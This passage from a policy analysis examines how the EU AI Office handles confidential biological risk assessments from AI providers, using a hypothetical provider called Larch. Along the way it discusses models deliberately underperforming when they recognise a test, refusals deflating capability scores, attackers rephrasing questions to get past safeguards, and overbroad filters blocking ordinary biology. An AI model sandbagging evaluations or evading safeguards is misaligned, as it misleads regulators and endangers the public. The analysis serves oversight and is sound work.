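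Under paragraph 2, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. This limit does not affect the Framework or the Model Report, which signatories send without being asked, but it applies when the Office requests more. The Office could justify asking for Larch's guide by arguing that a summary might hide a missing category of question. A request for every answer key Larch has ever used would be harder to justify.

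The Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that this standard puts regulators at a disadvantage, because they must prove necessity while a company can often obstruct them merely by claiming a trade secret. But paragraph 1 restricts the people who receive information and gives providers no right to withhold it. Gauci also quotes Article 78 as saying that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but those words do not appear in it. In any case, signatories have given up commercial redactions in their Frameworks and Reports.

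His complaint has more force for the detailed records that providers hand over only on request, because a dispute about necessity could cause real delay. But Gauci cites a February 2025 ruling against a credit-scoring company that refused to explain its method. According to Gauci, the Court of Justice held that trade secrecy cannot be a blanket ground for refusal and that an authority or court must weigh the interests in each case. The case concerned a person's rights under data protection law, so it supports the Office only by analogy.

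Paragraph 2 also requires "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures". It requires the authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it, but sets no fixed period. The Office has a good reason to keep old documents, because it needs the earlier version to see that a provider has loosened a criterion.

Fines are another reason for the Office to keep the Report. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the Commission's procedural rules, which entered into force on 10 August 2026. These rules allow the Commission to fine a provider up to five years after an infringement. Steps such as a request for documents restart the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court. If Larch broke the rules only on the day it released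 its model, 6 September 2027, the Office could plausibly keep the Report until September 2032, or until 2037 if it had opened an investigation.

Article 78(3) sets much stricter rules for police, border and asylum authorities. When such an authority develops a high-risk AI system itself, the technical documentation stays on its premises, and only inspectors with the appropriate security clearance may see it. Article 78 has no comparable rule for documents about dangerous biology. A Model Report leaves the provider's premises, and Article 78 does not require its readers to have a clearance.

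Paragraph 4 leaves the authorities free to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. The Office could therefore warn national authorities that a model gives dangerous help with biology, without passing on the questions that revealed the problem.

### Commercial value and danger to the public

Article 78 attaches the same general duties to trade secrets and public security, but for a biological criterion the two justify different degrees of secrecy.

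The owner of a trade secret can end its protection by disclosing it, so Larch may publish its pass mark whenever it likes. A trade secret also loses commercial value over time. A competitor would learn little from the pass mark for a model that Larch withdrew three years ago. While the pass mark has commercial value, that value is a reason to keep it from competitors, and from the public because competitors can read anything published, but a poor reason to keep it from a virologist on the Scientific Panel who has no stake in the market and a duty of secrecy.

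When a document is kept secret because it is dangerous, Larch's consent is not enough to allow publication, because other people would suffer the harm. How long the danger lasts depends on the content. A list of terms that trigger a filter helps attackers only while that filter, or one like it, is in use. An answer key that contains dangerous knowledge may remain hazardous after Larch has gone out of business. Danger is also a reason to restrict access within the Office, since a lawyer who checks deadlines does not need the answer key. But it is hardly a reason to keep a good filter rule from another responsible provider that could use it to protect its own model, so the only reason not to share the rule is commercial.

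A single document can contain both kinds of secret. If Larch marks its whole test report as a security matter, a pass mark of 80 out of 100 gets the same protection as the answer key, for the same length of time.

The implementing regulation allows the Commission to make companies separate such material, but only in proceedings that may end in a fine. The Commission may require a company to substantiate each claim of secrecy, supply a non-confidential version and briefly describe what it removed. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission may also release information despite a valid claim if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, but it must give notice and allow a week for objections. Gauci had called for a similar duty with a 30-day deadline, whereas the regulation lets the Commission choose the deadline. Article 78 does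 not require a provider to sort a Model Report in this way when first submitting it.

### Who else may receive the documents

National authorities can get access to some documents through the Office. Under the Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), the Office may request a provider's model documentation on their behalf. This documentation mainly covers general technical information, because the chapter leaves the extra documentation for systemic-risk models to the safety chapter. Article 88(2) of the Act is broader, letting market surveillance authorities ask the Commission to use its powers over model providers where this is necessary and proportionate for their own work.

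Information can also reach national authorities through finished AI systems, such as chatbots, that the Office supervises itself. The amended Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, lets the Office appoint outside experts to help monitor these systems and requires it to share the information the experts obtain with the relevant national authorities. Those authorities could therefore receive a description of a chatbot's biology filter even if the Office had not shared the underlying model's Report.

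The Commission may also hire independent experts to evaluate a model. Before appointing them, it must assess whether their information security is adequate. The experts must commit to following Article 78 and comply with Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which imposes a duty of professional secrecy that continues after their work ends. The Commission may dismiss an expert who fails to maintain the safeguards. The Scientific Panel has no automatic right to a provider's documents. It can submit a reasoned request to the Commission, which may then demand the information if the Panel needs it for its tasks and the demand is proportionate.

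Some documents could reach a competitor's outside advisers. Suppose the Commission proposes to fine Larch and cites a stricter criterion from a rival, Alder, to show what Larch could have done. Larch has a right to see the evidence against it, so it receives redacted versions of the documents that the Commission cites. The unredacted file goes only to a limited number of lawyers, economists and technical experts whom Larch has named but does not employ. They may not share its contents with anyone who has not signed the terms of disclosure, and the Commission can require them to read some or all of it on the Commission's premises.

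In exceptional cases, the Commission may withhold a document even from these advisers, if disclosure would harm Alder, the company that supplied it, more than Larch needs to see it. This test covers harm to Alder but does not mention harm to the public. That fits the regulation's purpose, since the Commission explains in a recital that the rules on fines are meant to provide "procedural safeguards for such providers". If Alder's document were the answer key to a biology test, the Commission would have to rely on Article 78's general protection of public security to keep it from Larch's experts.

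Paragraph 5 of Article 78 lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary, and a confidentiality arrangement with the other country must guarantee adequate protection. The paragraph does not require the provider's consent. It is unclear whether any existing arrangement covers AI model documents, because neither Article 78 nor the Commission's instructions to providers name one. The paragraph also limits exchange to "regulatory authorities", which may exclude the body with the most relevant experience, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. The Institute tests advanced models for biological risks but has no regulatory powers.

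### Submission and classification

Providers must send their documents through EU SEND, the Commission's secure transfer platform. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* states that the platform ensures confidentiality, integrity and authenticity, which means nobody else can read a document, alter it unnoticed or send it under a false name. The Commission's list of documents to send this way covers notifications, incident reports, Frameworks, Model Reports and the compliance reports of providers that have not signed the Code. It does not mention the detailed records that signatories keep on file, which contain most of the hazardous material.

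Separate Commission security rules from 2015 govern who can open a file after a secure transfer. They set four levels of classification, from "EU Restricted" to "EU Top Secret", according to how badly disclosure could harm the EU or its member states. From the second level upwards, readers must have both a security clearance and a need to know. The Commission can also use markings to limit the distribution of sensitive but unclassified information. A document that made a biological attack easier could plausibly qualify for classification, but damage to a company's profits would not by itself justify it.

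The Commission does not say in its instructions whether the Office classifies biological files or marks them as sensitive. It lists Model Reports alongside routine notifications and gives no separate route for hazardous annexes. Classification would protect the files better, but many of the academic biologists best able to judge a criterion lack the clearance to read classified files.

### The cyberattack of October 2026

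On 22 October 2026, the Commission detected an incident on its own systems. Four days later it established that this was a cyberattack, but it told the public only on 19 November, after Politico had reported it. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* reports that the spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, described an "AI generated cyber campaign" that misused a publicly available tool. The Commission had taken several applications offline as a precaution and had since restored most of them. It later told Infosecurity Magazine that the attack had targeted "individual systems" (*European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline*, 2026).

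Regnier denied that he knew of any ransom demand or that the Commission had hidden the incident. He also said that the investigation had so far found no evidence of a data breach "affecting Commission staff as a whole". This does not rule out a breach affecting some of the staff, or one involving documents from companies. He would not say who was responsible or whether the attack was over, and he did not name the services it had hit.

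The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* reports that the cyberattack disrupted the Commission's systems for around ten days, mainly affecting personnel tools, including those for salaries and medical expenses. TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools* adds that the attack briefly hit the translation services. The EU's cybersecurity team, CERT-EU, identified the attackers' tool as ARTEX, which uses AI to search computer systems for weaknesses.

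None of these reports mentions the AI Office's files. That is weak evidence that the files are safe, because the Commission did not publish a full list of affected systems and was still investigating.

At least two other intrusions had hit the Commission earlier in 2026. Insurance Journal's *EU Discloses January Cyberattack That Exposed Some Staff Data* (2026) describes an attack, detected on 30 January, on the infrastructure that manages the Commission's mobile devices. The attack may have exposed staff contact details, and the Commission said it contained the incident within nine hours. In March, according to CERT-EU, an attacker used a compromise of the security tool Trivy to steal a key to one of the Commission's cloud accounts. The key gave control over other Commission accounts, and the attacker then searched for more keys and passwords. Bloomberg Government's *European Commission’s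 Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026) reported that the attacker may have taken internal data, though the Commission said its internal systems were unaffected.

Article 78 requires adequate measures rather than a perfect record, so these incidents do not prove that the Office breaks it. The March attack is the most relevant to storing biological criteria because a single stolen key opened several accounts.

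### Several providers' criteria in one place

Suppose that five providers each have a 2 per cent chance per year of losing their biological criteria to a thief, and that these risks are independent. The chance that all five lose them in the same year is about three in a billion. If the Office holds copies of all five sets and has the same 2 per cent risk, the chance that a thief gets all five rises to about one in fifty. The yearly risk to each provider's criteria also nearly doubles, to just under 4 per cent, because they could be stolen from either the provider or the Office.

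A thief with all five sets could compare them, find a category of question that one provider had overlooked, and ask that provider's model those questions. The Office would want to make the same comparison to close the gap. If four providers list a hazardous category that Larch has left out, an official can notice the omission without being a biologist. The official could not learn this from Larch's Report alone, which would show only a success rate of 99 per cent. Agreement among the five providers is less informative, since they may all have missed the same thing if they consulted the same few experts.

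The Office can get much of this benefit without collecting the most dangerous material. It could store tiers, pass marks and category headings from all providers together. It could then read the answer keys and full guides one provider at a time, on an isolated computer or at the provider's premises. Gauci recommends secure facilities of this kind and cites the ones where he says experts examine trading algorithms for the EU's securities regulator. The rule limiting the Office to strictly necessary data also favours this arrangement.

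The drawback is that two providers can use the same heading for different rules. Both might list "toxins", but one provider's rule might block ordinary questions about food poisoning while the other's blocks almost nothing. To discover the difference, the Office would have to read both rules or put the same questions to both models.

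## Who reads and tests the biological evidence

An official must understand toxins to judge whether two providers mean the same thing by the word. The AI Office can draw on its own staff, contractors, the Scientific Panel and the outside testers whom providers appoint.

### The Office's own staff

The Office had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July 2026, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Of these, 38 worked in the AI safety unit, which supervises the most advanced models. That same week, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit's staff at 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, relaying Politico, put it at 37. If the unit divided its staff evenly among the four risks in the Code, nine or ten people would cover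 all CBRN risks.

There is no public figure for how many of them are biologists, and the Commission does not name most of its junior officials. According to tportal, the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Matthieu Delescluse, who took over in January 2026, has a doctorate in neuroscience but spent his career on subjects such as telecoms policy and roaming charges. Simon Möller, who leads the work on AI safety, came from Google. Neither man is a virologist, though their backgrounds help with reading a scientific report and understanding how a large company tests its products.

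The Office may grow. Soares reports that the Commission has proposed new posts, which depend on the EU budget for 2027. An Associated Press story on KIRO 7 on 31 July made the hiring sound imminent, saying that the EU was expanding the Office with "an additional 38 people". Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the number at about 40, spread over 2027 and shared between the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance. The safety unit would therefore get only some of the posts, and none are reserved for biologists.

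Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that supervising the most capable models will probably take more than 150 people, and that EU pay scales make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article reporting that in late September the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needs for enforcement.

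The shortage is less severe if the safety chapter applies to only 5 to 15 providers, as its drafters assumed. The unit would then have between two and eight people per provider, which is enough to read every Model Report carefully but not to design and run biological tests as well, so the Office has hired others to do the testing.

### The consortium led by FAR.AI

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety and tests models for weaknesses, leads the group that won the Office's three-year contract on CBRN risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names two partners: SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk management. The group also has three subcontractors. Nemesys Insights contributes expertise on CBRN threats, Equistamp builds tests, and GovAI, a research organisation that published a report on biological risk assessment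 in October 2026, works on threat models.

The CBRN lot is one of six in a tender that *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* valued at €9,080,000. It was worth about €1.8 million, or €600,000 a year for six organisations and four kinds of weapon. That would pay for a few specialists, but a large laboratory study with human participants could use much of a year's budget.

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, sets out the work. The contractors must:

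- hold workshops with the Office that produce a risk model, scenarios and "corresponding thresholds";
- build new tests that are private to the Commission, and fit existing public tests into the same framework;
- write a standard procedure and a reporting template for assessing risk with these tests;
- carry out red-teaming (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) and uplift studies when the Office asks for them;
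- brief the Office regularly on new models, incidents and methods.

The thresholds matter most for judging a provider's criteria. At present, the Office can ask whether Larch justified its tier and applied it consistently. With its own threshold, the Office could also ask whether the tier is too high. If the Office's scenarios suggest that a model becomes dangerous at 60 correct answers out of 100, Larch would have to explain why it set its tier at 80. The private tests also help because Larch cannot train its model on questions it has never seen.

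SecureBio will supply existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for threats that these do not cover (SecureBio, 2026). It will also measure how well human experts do on the same tests, which is essential because a score of 60 is hard to interpret without knowing whether a trained virologist would score 30 or 90.

Neither FAR.AI nor SecureBio mentions reading providers' Frameworks or Model Reports, though FAR.AI promises "assessments of frontier AI models". The Office could show them these documents in confidence under Article 78, but then organisations that may also want to work for a provider will see its confidential criteria and those of its competitors. If the Office does not share the documents, its best-qualified biologists will build tests without knowing what providers have already tried.

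### The Scientific Panel

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the Panel's 60 members on 1 June. They serve in a personal capacity for two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) asked candidates for expertise in at least one of eight areas. CBRN shared an area with manipulation, discrimination, loss of control and several other subjects, while cyber offence had its own. The Commission could therefore have filled all 60 seats without choosing a biologist. However, at least two people on its list have a record in biosecurity. Cassidy Nelson co-wrote the 2020 paper on risk chains that Qureshi and colleagues applied to ESM3, and Jassi Pannu has worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Most of the other members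 are known for work on computer science, law or AI policy.

Members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one from the day they apply until their term ends. They also declare their jobs, consultancies and research funding from the previous five years, their larger current investments, and relevant interests of close family. The Commission publishes these declarations. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) notes that an earlier draft required experts to have no conflict of interest, while the final rules require only independence from providers. A biologist who stopped advising Larch in August could therefore have applied in September if she declared that work.

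Members sign a declaration of confidentiality and must follow the Commission's security rules for classified and sensitive information. The Commission can dismiss a member who breaches professional secrecy or is no longer independent.

The Panel's main power is to send the Office a qualified alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). With all 60 seats filled, that is 31 votes, so Nelson and Pannu would need to persuade 29 colleagues. The alert must give reasons. The Commission may then demand documents or test the model, but it does not have to.

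The Panel can also ask the Commission to send a provider a request for information, but the Panel must justify the request without having seen the documents it wants. This is easier when the model is already on the market, because members can test it. A member who suspects that Larch's refusal guide omits a category of dangerous question can put such questions to the model and cite the answers in support of the request. She could collect refusals of ordinary vaccine questions in the same way, but she could not easily base an alert on them, because an alert has to concern a risk and an overly broad refusal rule makes the model safer in that narrow sense.

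The Panel depends on the Office in several ways. The Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre run the Panel's secretariat, which consults the Panel's chair and then appoints the members who draft an alert. Members are paid for tasks the Office requests, so those who start an alert on their own initiative are apparently unpaid. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is both a member of the Panel and the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, a post announced in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These ties make the Panel a weaker check on the Office, though they don't give any company influence over the Panel.

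The Panel has had little time to deal with biology. It first met in the summer of 2026, and a special meeting on 9 October was about models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them and AI that improves itself.

### The evaluators that providers appoint

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, a signatory must have independent external evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own testing. The evaluators must know the risk well, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. Signs of sufficient expertise include a relevant doctorate, a widely used test that the evaluator designed, or three years of work in the field. Since the Code treats CBRN as a single risk, a team of chemists could arguably qualify without a biologist.

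The signatory must give the evaluators adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. This version matters for biology because evaluators cannot measure a model's biological knowledge if it refuses every question. Evaluators also get relevant information, such as earlier test results, and enough computing power. The signatory may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions without permission, so it cannot use them to learn the contents of a private test.

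The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time for most risks and methods. If Larch wants to release its model on 6 September 2027, it should give the evaluators access by 9 August. Four weeks is enough to test the model with written questions and have experts try to get round the safeguards. It is far too short for an uplift study that involves recruiting 200 beginners, training them in laboratory safety and watching them work, so the evaluators would have to rely on quicker and less realistic evidence.

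Unless its model qualifies for the "similarly safe or safer" exemption, a signatory can go without evaluators only if it starts looking early, for example through a public call, and still fails to find a qualified one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in the Model Report why it had no evaluator. The Code does not specify how much to allow. A cautious provider might lower the highest test score it accepts from 80 to 70, while a less cautious one might only add a sentence to its Report.

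The Office has begun to check compliance with this duty. In its first formal requests for information, sent on 29 August 2026, it asked some providers about independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

Even a good external evaluation can leave the provider's criteria unexamined, because the evaluators' task under the Code is only to test the model. An evaluator can report that Larch's model answered 75 of 100 questions correctly without considering whether 80 was a sensible pass mark.

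### The same experts in several roles

Several organisations and people have more than one of these roles. SecureBio had a contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before the Office hired it. OpenAI has used both SecureBio and FAR.AI as outside testers. SaferAI also has a British government contract connected with the AI Security Institute's risk methods, and it helped organise an open letter urging the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, and Markus Anderljung, who has led policy research at GovAI, both sit on the Scientific Panel. The Panel's rule on independence does not exclude them, because neither organisation is a provider.

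People also move between these groups. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang was at Scale AI when he wrote a study of biological uplift with colleagues from SecureBio and two universities. The Hindustan Times reports that he has worked at OpenAI since June 2026.

Such arrangements can produce unreliable evidence even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose an invented tester, Tern, wrote 100 virology questions for Larch and advised it to set the pass mark at 80. The Office then asks Tern whether that pass mark is sound. If Tern says no, it admits that its earlier advice was wrong and may lose Larch's next contract. And if Tern's questions left out a whole category of hazard, Tern will probably leave it out again when it writes the Office's private test. Larch's own results, the external evaluation and the Office's test would then agree, and an official could mistake this for three independent confirmations.

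Reviewers can also be biased towards strictness. People usually join biosecurity organisations because they think the danger is serious, and they have little to gain from pointing out that a filter blocks vaccine research. The tasks in the tender all concern risk, and none involves counting the legitimate questions that a model refuses. The consortium is therefore better placed to find criteria that allow too much than criteria that block too much.

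The reply is that almost nobody else can do the work. A tester needs to know laboratory biology, how to draw answers out of a model and how to handle the results safely. Providers control access to models without safeguards, so anyone with real testing experience has probably worked with a provider. If the Office excluded all such people, it would have to rely more on what providers tell it. A notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, records a contract that went to SaferAI in October 2025 without open competition, on the grounds of "absence of competition for technical reasons". That is weak evidence that nobody else could have done the job, because it was the buyer's own justification for not inviting bids.

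Strict rules on conflicts of interest could also lead to fewer independent tests. If the few qualified testers had to choose between working for the Office and working for providers, more providers would fail to find an external evaluator and could use the Code's exception.

The argument from scarcity is convincing for testing models but much less so for judging content rules. A virologist who has never tested an AI model can still say whether a question is routine in her laboratory, and European universities and public health institutes employ many virologists with no ties to an AI company. The Office could leave model testing to Tern and ask some of these scientists to read Larch's refusal guide, or just a sample of the blocked questions, which would be less hazardous than an answer key. It could also bar Tern from seeing files on its own recent clients. The Panel's members must declare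 their interests publicly, but FAR.AI's announcement mentions no comparable rule for the consortium.

### British spending

In October 2026 the United Kingdom announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, more than fifty times the value of the EU's CBRN lot. According to the government's text, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the Lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. The two sums are not directly comparable because the Lab will not review companies' risk assessments.

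Britain's AI Security Institute is a closer counterpart to the Office's testers. In *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, Reid (2026) reports that the Institute will get an extra £120 million (misprinted as euros in the article). The Institute can therefore afford much more testing than the Office.

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the Lab up to £200 million between them, mostly in computing power and free use of their models. That could make up two-thirds of its resources, so the Lab could hardly serve as an independent external evaluator of either company's models under the Code.

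## How to judge a provider's biological risk assessment

Anyone who reads a Model Report for the Office has to decide whether the provider's conclusion follows from its evidence. An official, contractor or Panel member can work through five questions:

1. Is the capability tier measurable, and is it at the right level?
2. Did the testers draw out everything the model can do?
3. Do the test scores predict real harm?
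4. Do the safeguards hold when someone attacks them?
5. Do the content rules catch dangerous biology and spare ordinary biology?

A mistake at an early step makes the later steps unreliable. For example, if the testers drew out only part of the model's ability, a low score is no evidence that the model is below the tier. The Code has detailed rules on drawing out a model's ability and testing its safeguards, but much less on how scores relate to harm and almost nothing on how to avoid restricting ordinary biology.

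### Is the tier in the right place?

A tier can be precise enough for any two teams to apply it the same way and still be set at the wrong level. Suppose Larch says its model becomes dangerous when it raises beginners' success rate at a laboratory task by 20 percentage points. If 5 in 100 beginners succeed with the internet alone and 20 in 100 succeed with the model, the number of capable people has quadrupled, but the model stays below the tier because the increase is only 15 points. A tier defined as a doubling of the success rate would be too strict for very hard tasks, because a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 would count as dangerous.

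*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes the "absence of consensus on what constitutes meaningful novice uplift". A reviewer can still describe the most capable model that would fall just below Larch's tier and ask whether Larch should release it without further safeguards. Larch should have an answer ready, because it has to justify its tiers in the Framework.

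A study from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks, so that a model could still get a closer look if its capability tier were misplaced. The most rigorous and costly tests would not apply to every model.

### Did the testers draw out the model's full ability?

A low score can result from weak testing. Suppose Larch's model answers 60 of 100 virology questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and refuses the other 25. If refusals count as wrong answers, the model scores 60, well below the pass mark of 80. But it answered 80 per cent of the questions it attempted correctly. A version without refusal training would reach the pass mark if it did as well on the 25 refused questions.

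In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave refusals a score of 0 when they tested models alone on a long virology task, and they list refusals among the limitations of that result. Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, testing teams must have enough engineering support to find refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". They must also guard against a model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms.

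The tools that a model can use matter too. The Frontier Model Forum, founded by leading AI companies, describes agents that add planning, memory and outside software to a model and can carry out complex workflows on their own (*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, 2026). A test of the model alone would miss what these additions contribute, so the Code requires testers to match the tools and supporting software that the provider expects people to use. According to the programme of a working group on biological evaluations at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), an American non-profit, a result describes a specified system under a specified procedure, and a change to either can alter the score. A statement such as "the model scored 60" is therefore incomplete without the system prompt, the tools, the safeguards, the scoring method and the resources that the testers had.

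Seeing how the score changes with effort would help a reviewer most. If Larch's model scores 60 with one attempt per question, 68 with the best of ten and 76 with the best of a hundred, the score is still climbing and the testers stopped too soon. If the scores are 60, 62 and 62, more attempts would add little. Larch must describe in the Report how it drew out the model's ability, but the Code does not ask for scores at different numbers of attempts.

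### Do test scores predict real harm?

A written test measures what a model knows. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a controlled study is a common way to find out what people can achieve with a model. The largest public study of this kind in a biology laboratory, by Hong and colleagues, shows that a clear answer is hard to get even with a careful design.

Between June and August 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet only. The participants received safety training and a short course on using AI models, but no instruction in the laboratory techniques. They attempted five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known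 genetic sequence, using a stand-in virus. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI models (5.2 per cent) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

A provider can't use this trial to show that AI models don't help beginners, because it was too small. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without AI models and 40.4 per cent with them. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6 to roughly 12 per cent.

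Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the task of growing cells, 68.8 per cent of participants succeeded with AI models and 55.3 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a statistically significant difference. The group with AI models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In a post-hoc analysis, added after the main plan, the team pooled the tasks and estimated that AI models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with AI models making success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

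The participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. Two-fifths of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. The providers' safety classifiers were switched off, so output filters do not explain the weak result. On the other hand, the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so a real attempt would have been harder. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The models date from mid-2025, and their makers have since released much more capable ones.

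The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but it had no authority over the design. The team also registered its main measure in advance, so it could not have picked a more favorable one afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues studied tasks done at a computer, which are closer to the written tests that providers commonly use. Their 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with AI models and with the internet alone. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, each worked under only one of these conditions, typically on a single task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

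AI models raised the participants' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in each group. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5. On a test of practical virology, beginners with AI models scored 27.7 per cent, against 5.1 per cent for beginners without them and 22.2 per cent for experts. The beginners with AI models beat the experts on three of the four tests where the two groups could be compared. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI models, so these results do not show that the beginners had become better virologists.

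Models working alone often did better than the beginners who used them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2 per cent, almost twice the beginners' score. A reviewer should therefore not treat a trial with beginners as a measure of a model's full ability. AI models brought no gain on one task set, for which everyone received the key scientific paper. Participants with AI models scored 53.4 per cent on it, against 58.2 per cent for those without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models had less to add because participants could read the paper provided instead of searching the literature. They think the correction of major errors may explain the gains on other tests better than help with gathering information does.

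The two studies are compatible, because a model can help a beginner answer a question on a screen without enabling the same person to finish a laboratory procedure. They bear on different claims that Larch might make:

- If Larch claims that its model adds nothing to the internet, the study by Zhang and colleagues makes this hard to believe for computer-based tasks.
- If Larch's model has a high written score but Larch claims that such scores exaggerate practical help, the laboratory trial supports the general point. It does not tell the reviewer how much to subtract for a newer model.
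- If Larch reports that its own trial found no significant difference, the reviewer should ask how large a difference the trial could have detected.

Neither study tested whether AI models help experts cause greater harm, which is also part of the Code's definition of biological risk. A reviewer cannot accept a conclusion about experts if the only evidence is about beginners.

### What five random samples can show

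A reviewer can check some of a provider's claims by reading what the model wrote. Measure 7.3 of the Code requires the Report to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Suppose that Larch's scoring program wrongly marked 5 per cent of the answers as harmless. If the samples are drawn independently, the chance that all five were marked correctly is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, so the reviewer has only a 23 per cent chance of seeing at least one wrongly marked answer. The reviewer would need 59 samples to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

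| Share of items with the fault | Chance that five samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 50% | 97% | 5 |

The minimum of five samples per evaluation is enough to reveal a gross fault, such as the model refusing half the questions, but is unlikely to reveal a rare one. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that affects 5 per cent of items, a reviewer needs 59 samples, or 45 if the test has only 100 questions and no sample repeats. Even 45 is nine times the minimum. If the fault affects 5 per cent of the items in each of ten evaluations, five samples from each give the reviewer a 92 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

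These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every faulty answer. A reviewer who notices only half of them has a 12 per cent chance of finding one among five. The Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, but a larger sample would not reveal a category of hazard that Larch left out of the test. It also would not show how many legitimate users Larch's filters block, because the samples come from tests rather than from scientists at work.

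### Do the safeguards hold under attack?

Larch's safeguards stopped 990 of 1,000 hazardous questions, but this average rate is a poor guide to whether a persistent attacker would succeed. If an attacker rephrased one dangerous question 100 times, and each version independently had a 1 per cent chance of getting through, the attacker would succeed 63 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent. Similar phrasings may all fail for the same reason, while one good trick may defeat the filter on every subject.

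A reviewer needs to know how long skilled attackers took to bypass the model's safeguards, whether their method worked for other questions, and how useful the model's answers were afterwards. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, recommends reporting how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do. Performance matters because some bypass methods may also make the model's answers worse.

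Appendix 3.3 of the Code requires this testing to be more thorough the more the provider's decision depends on its safeguards. Larch's case for release rests almost entirely on them, so a quick test would not be enough. Larch must also consider how the safeguards have already failed and the chance that they will become less effective.

Ordinary beginners can be useful testers as well as attackers. In the study of computer-based tasks, 89.6 per cent of the participants with AI models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards. The abstract's claim that they "reported little difficulty" is too strong, because the figure includes participants who never mentioned safeguards. Even so, the result should worry a provider whose only evidence comes from elaborate attacks. Larch could give beginners a suitably disguised hazardous task and see how often the safeguards hinder them.

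### Do the rules spare ordinary biology?

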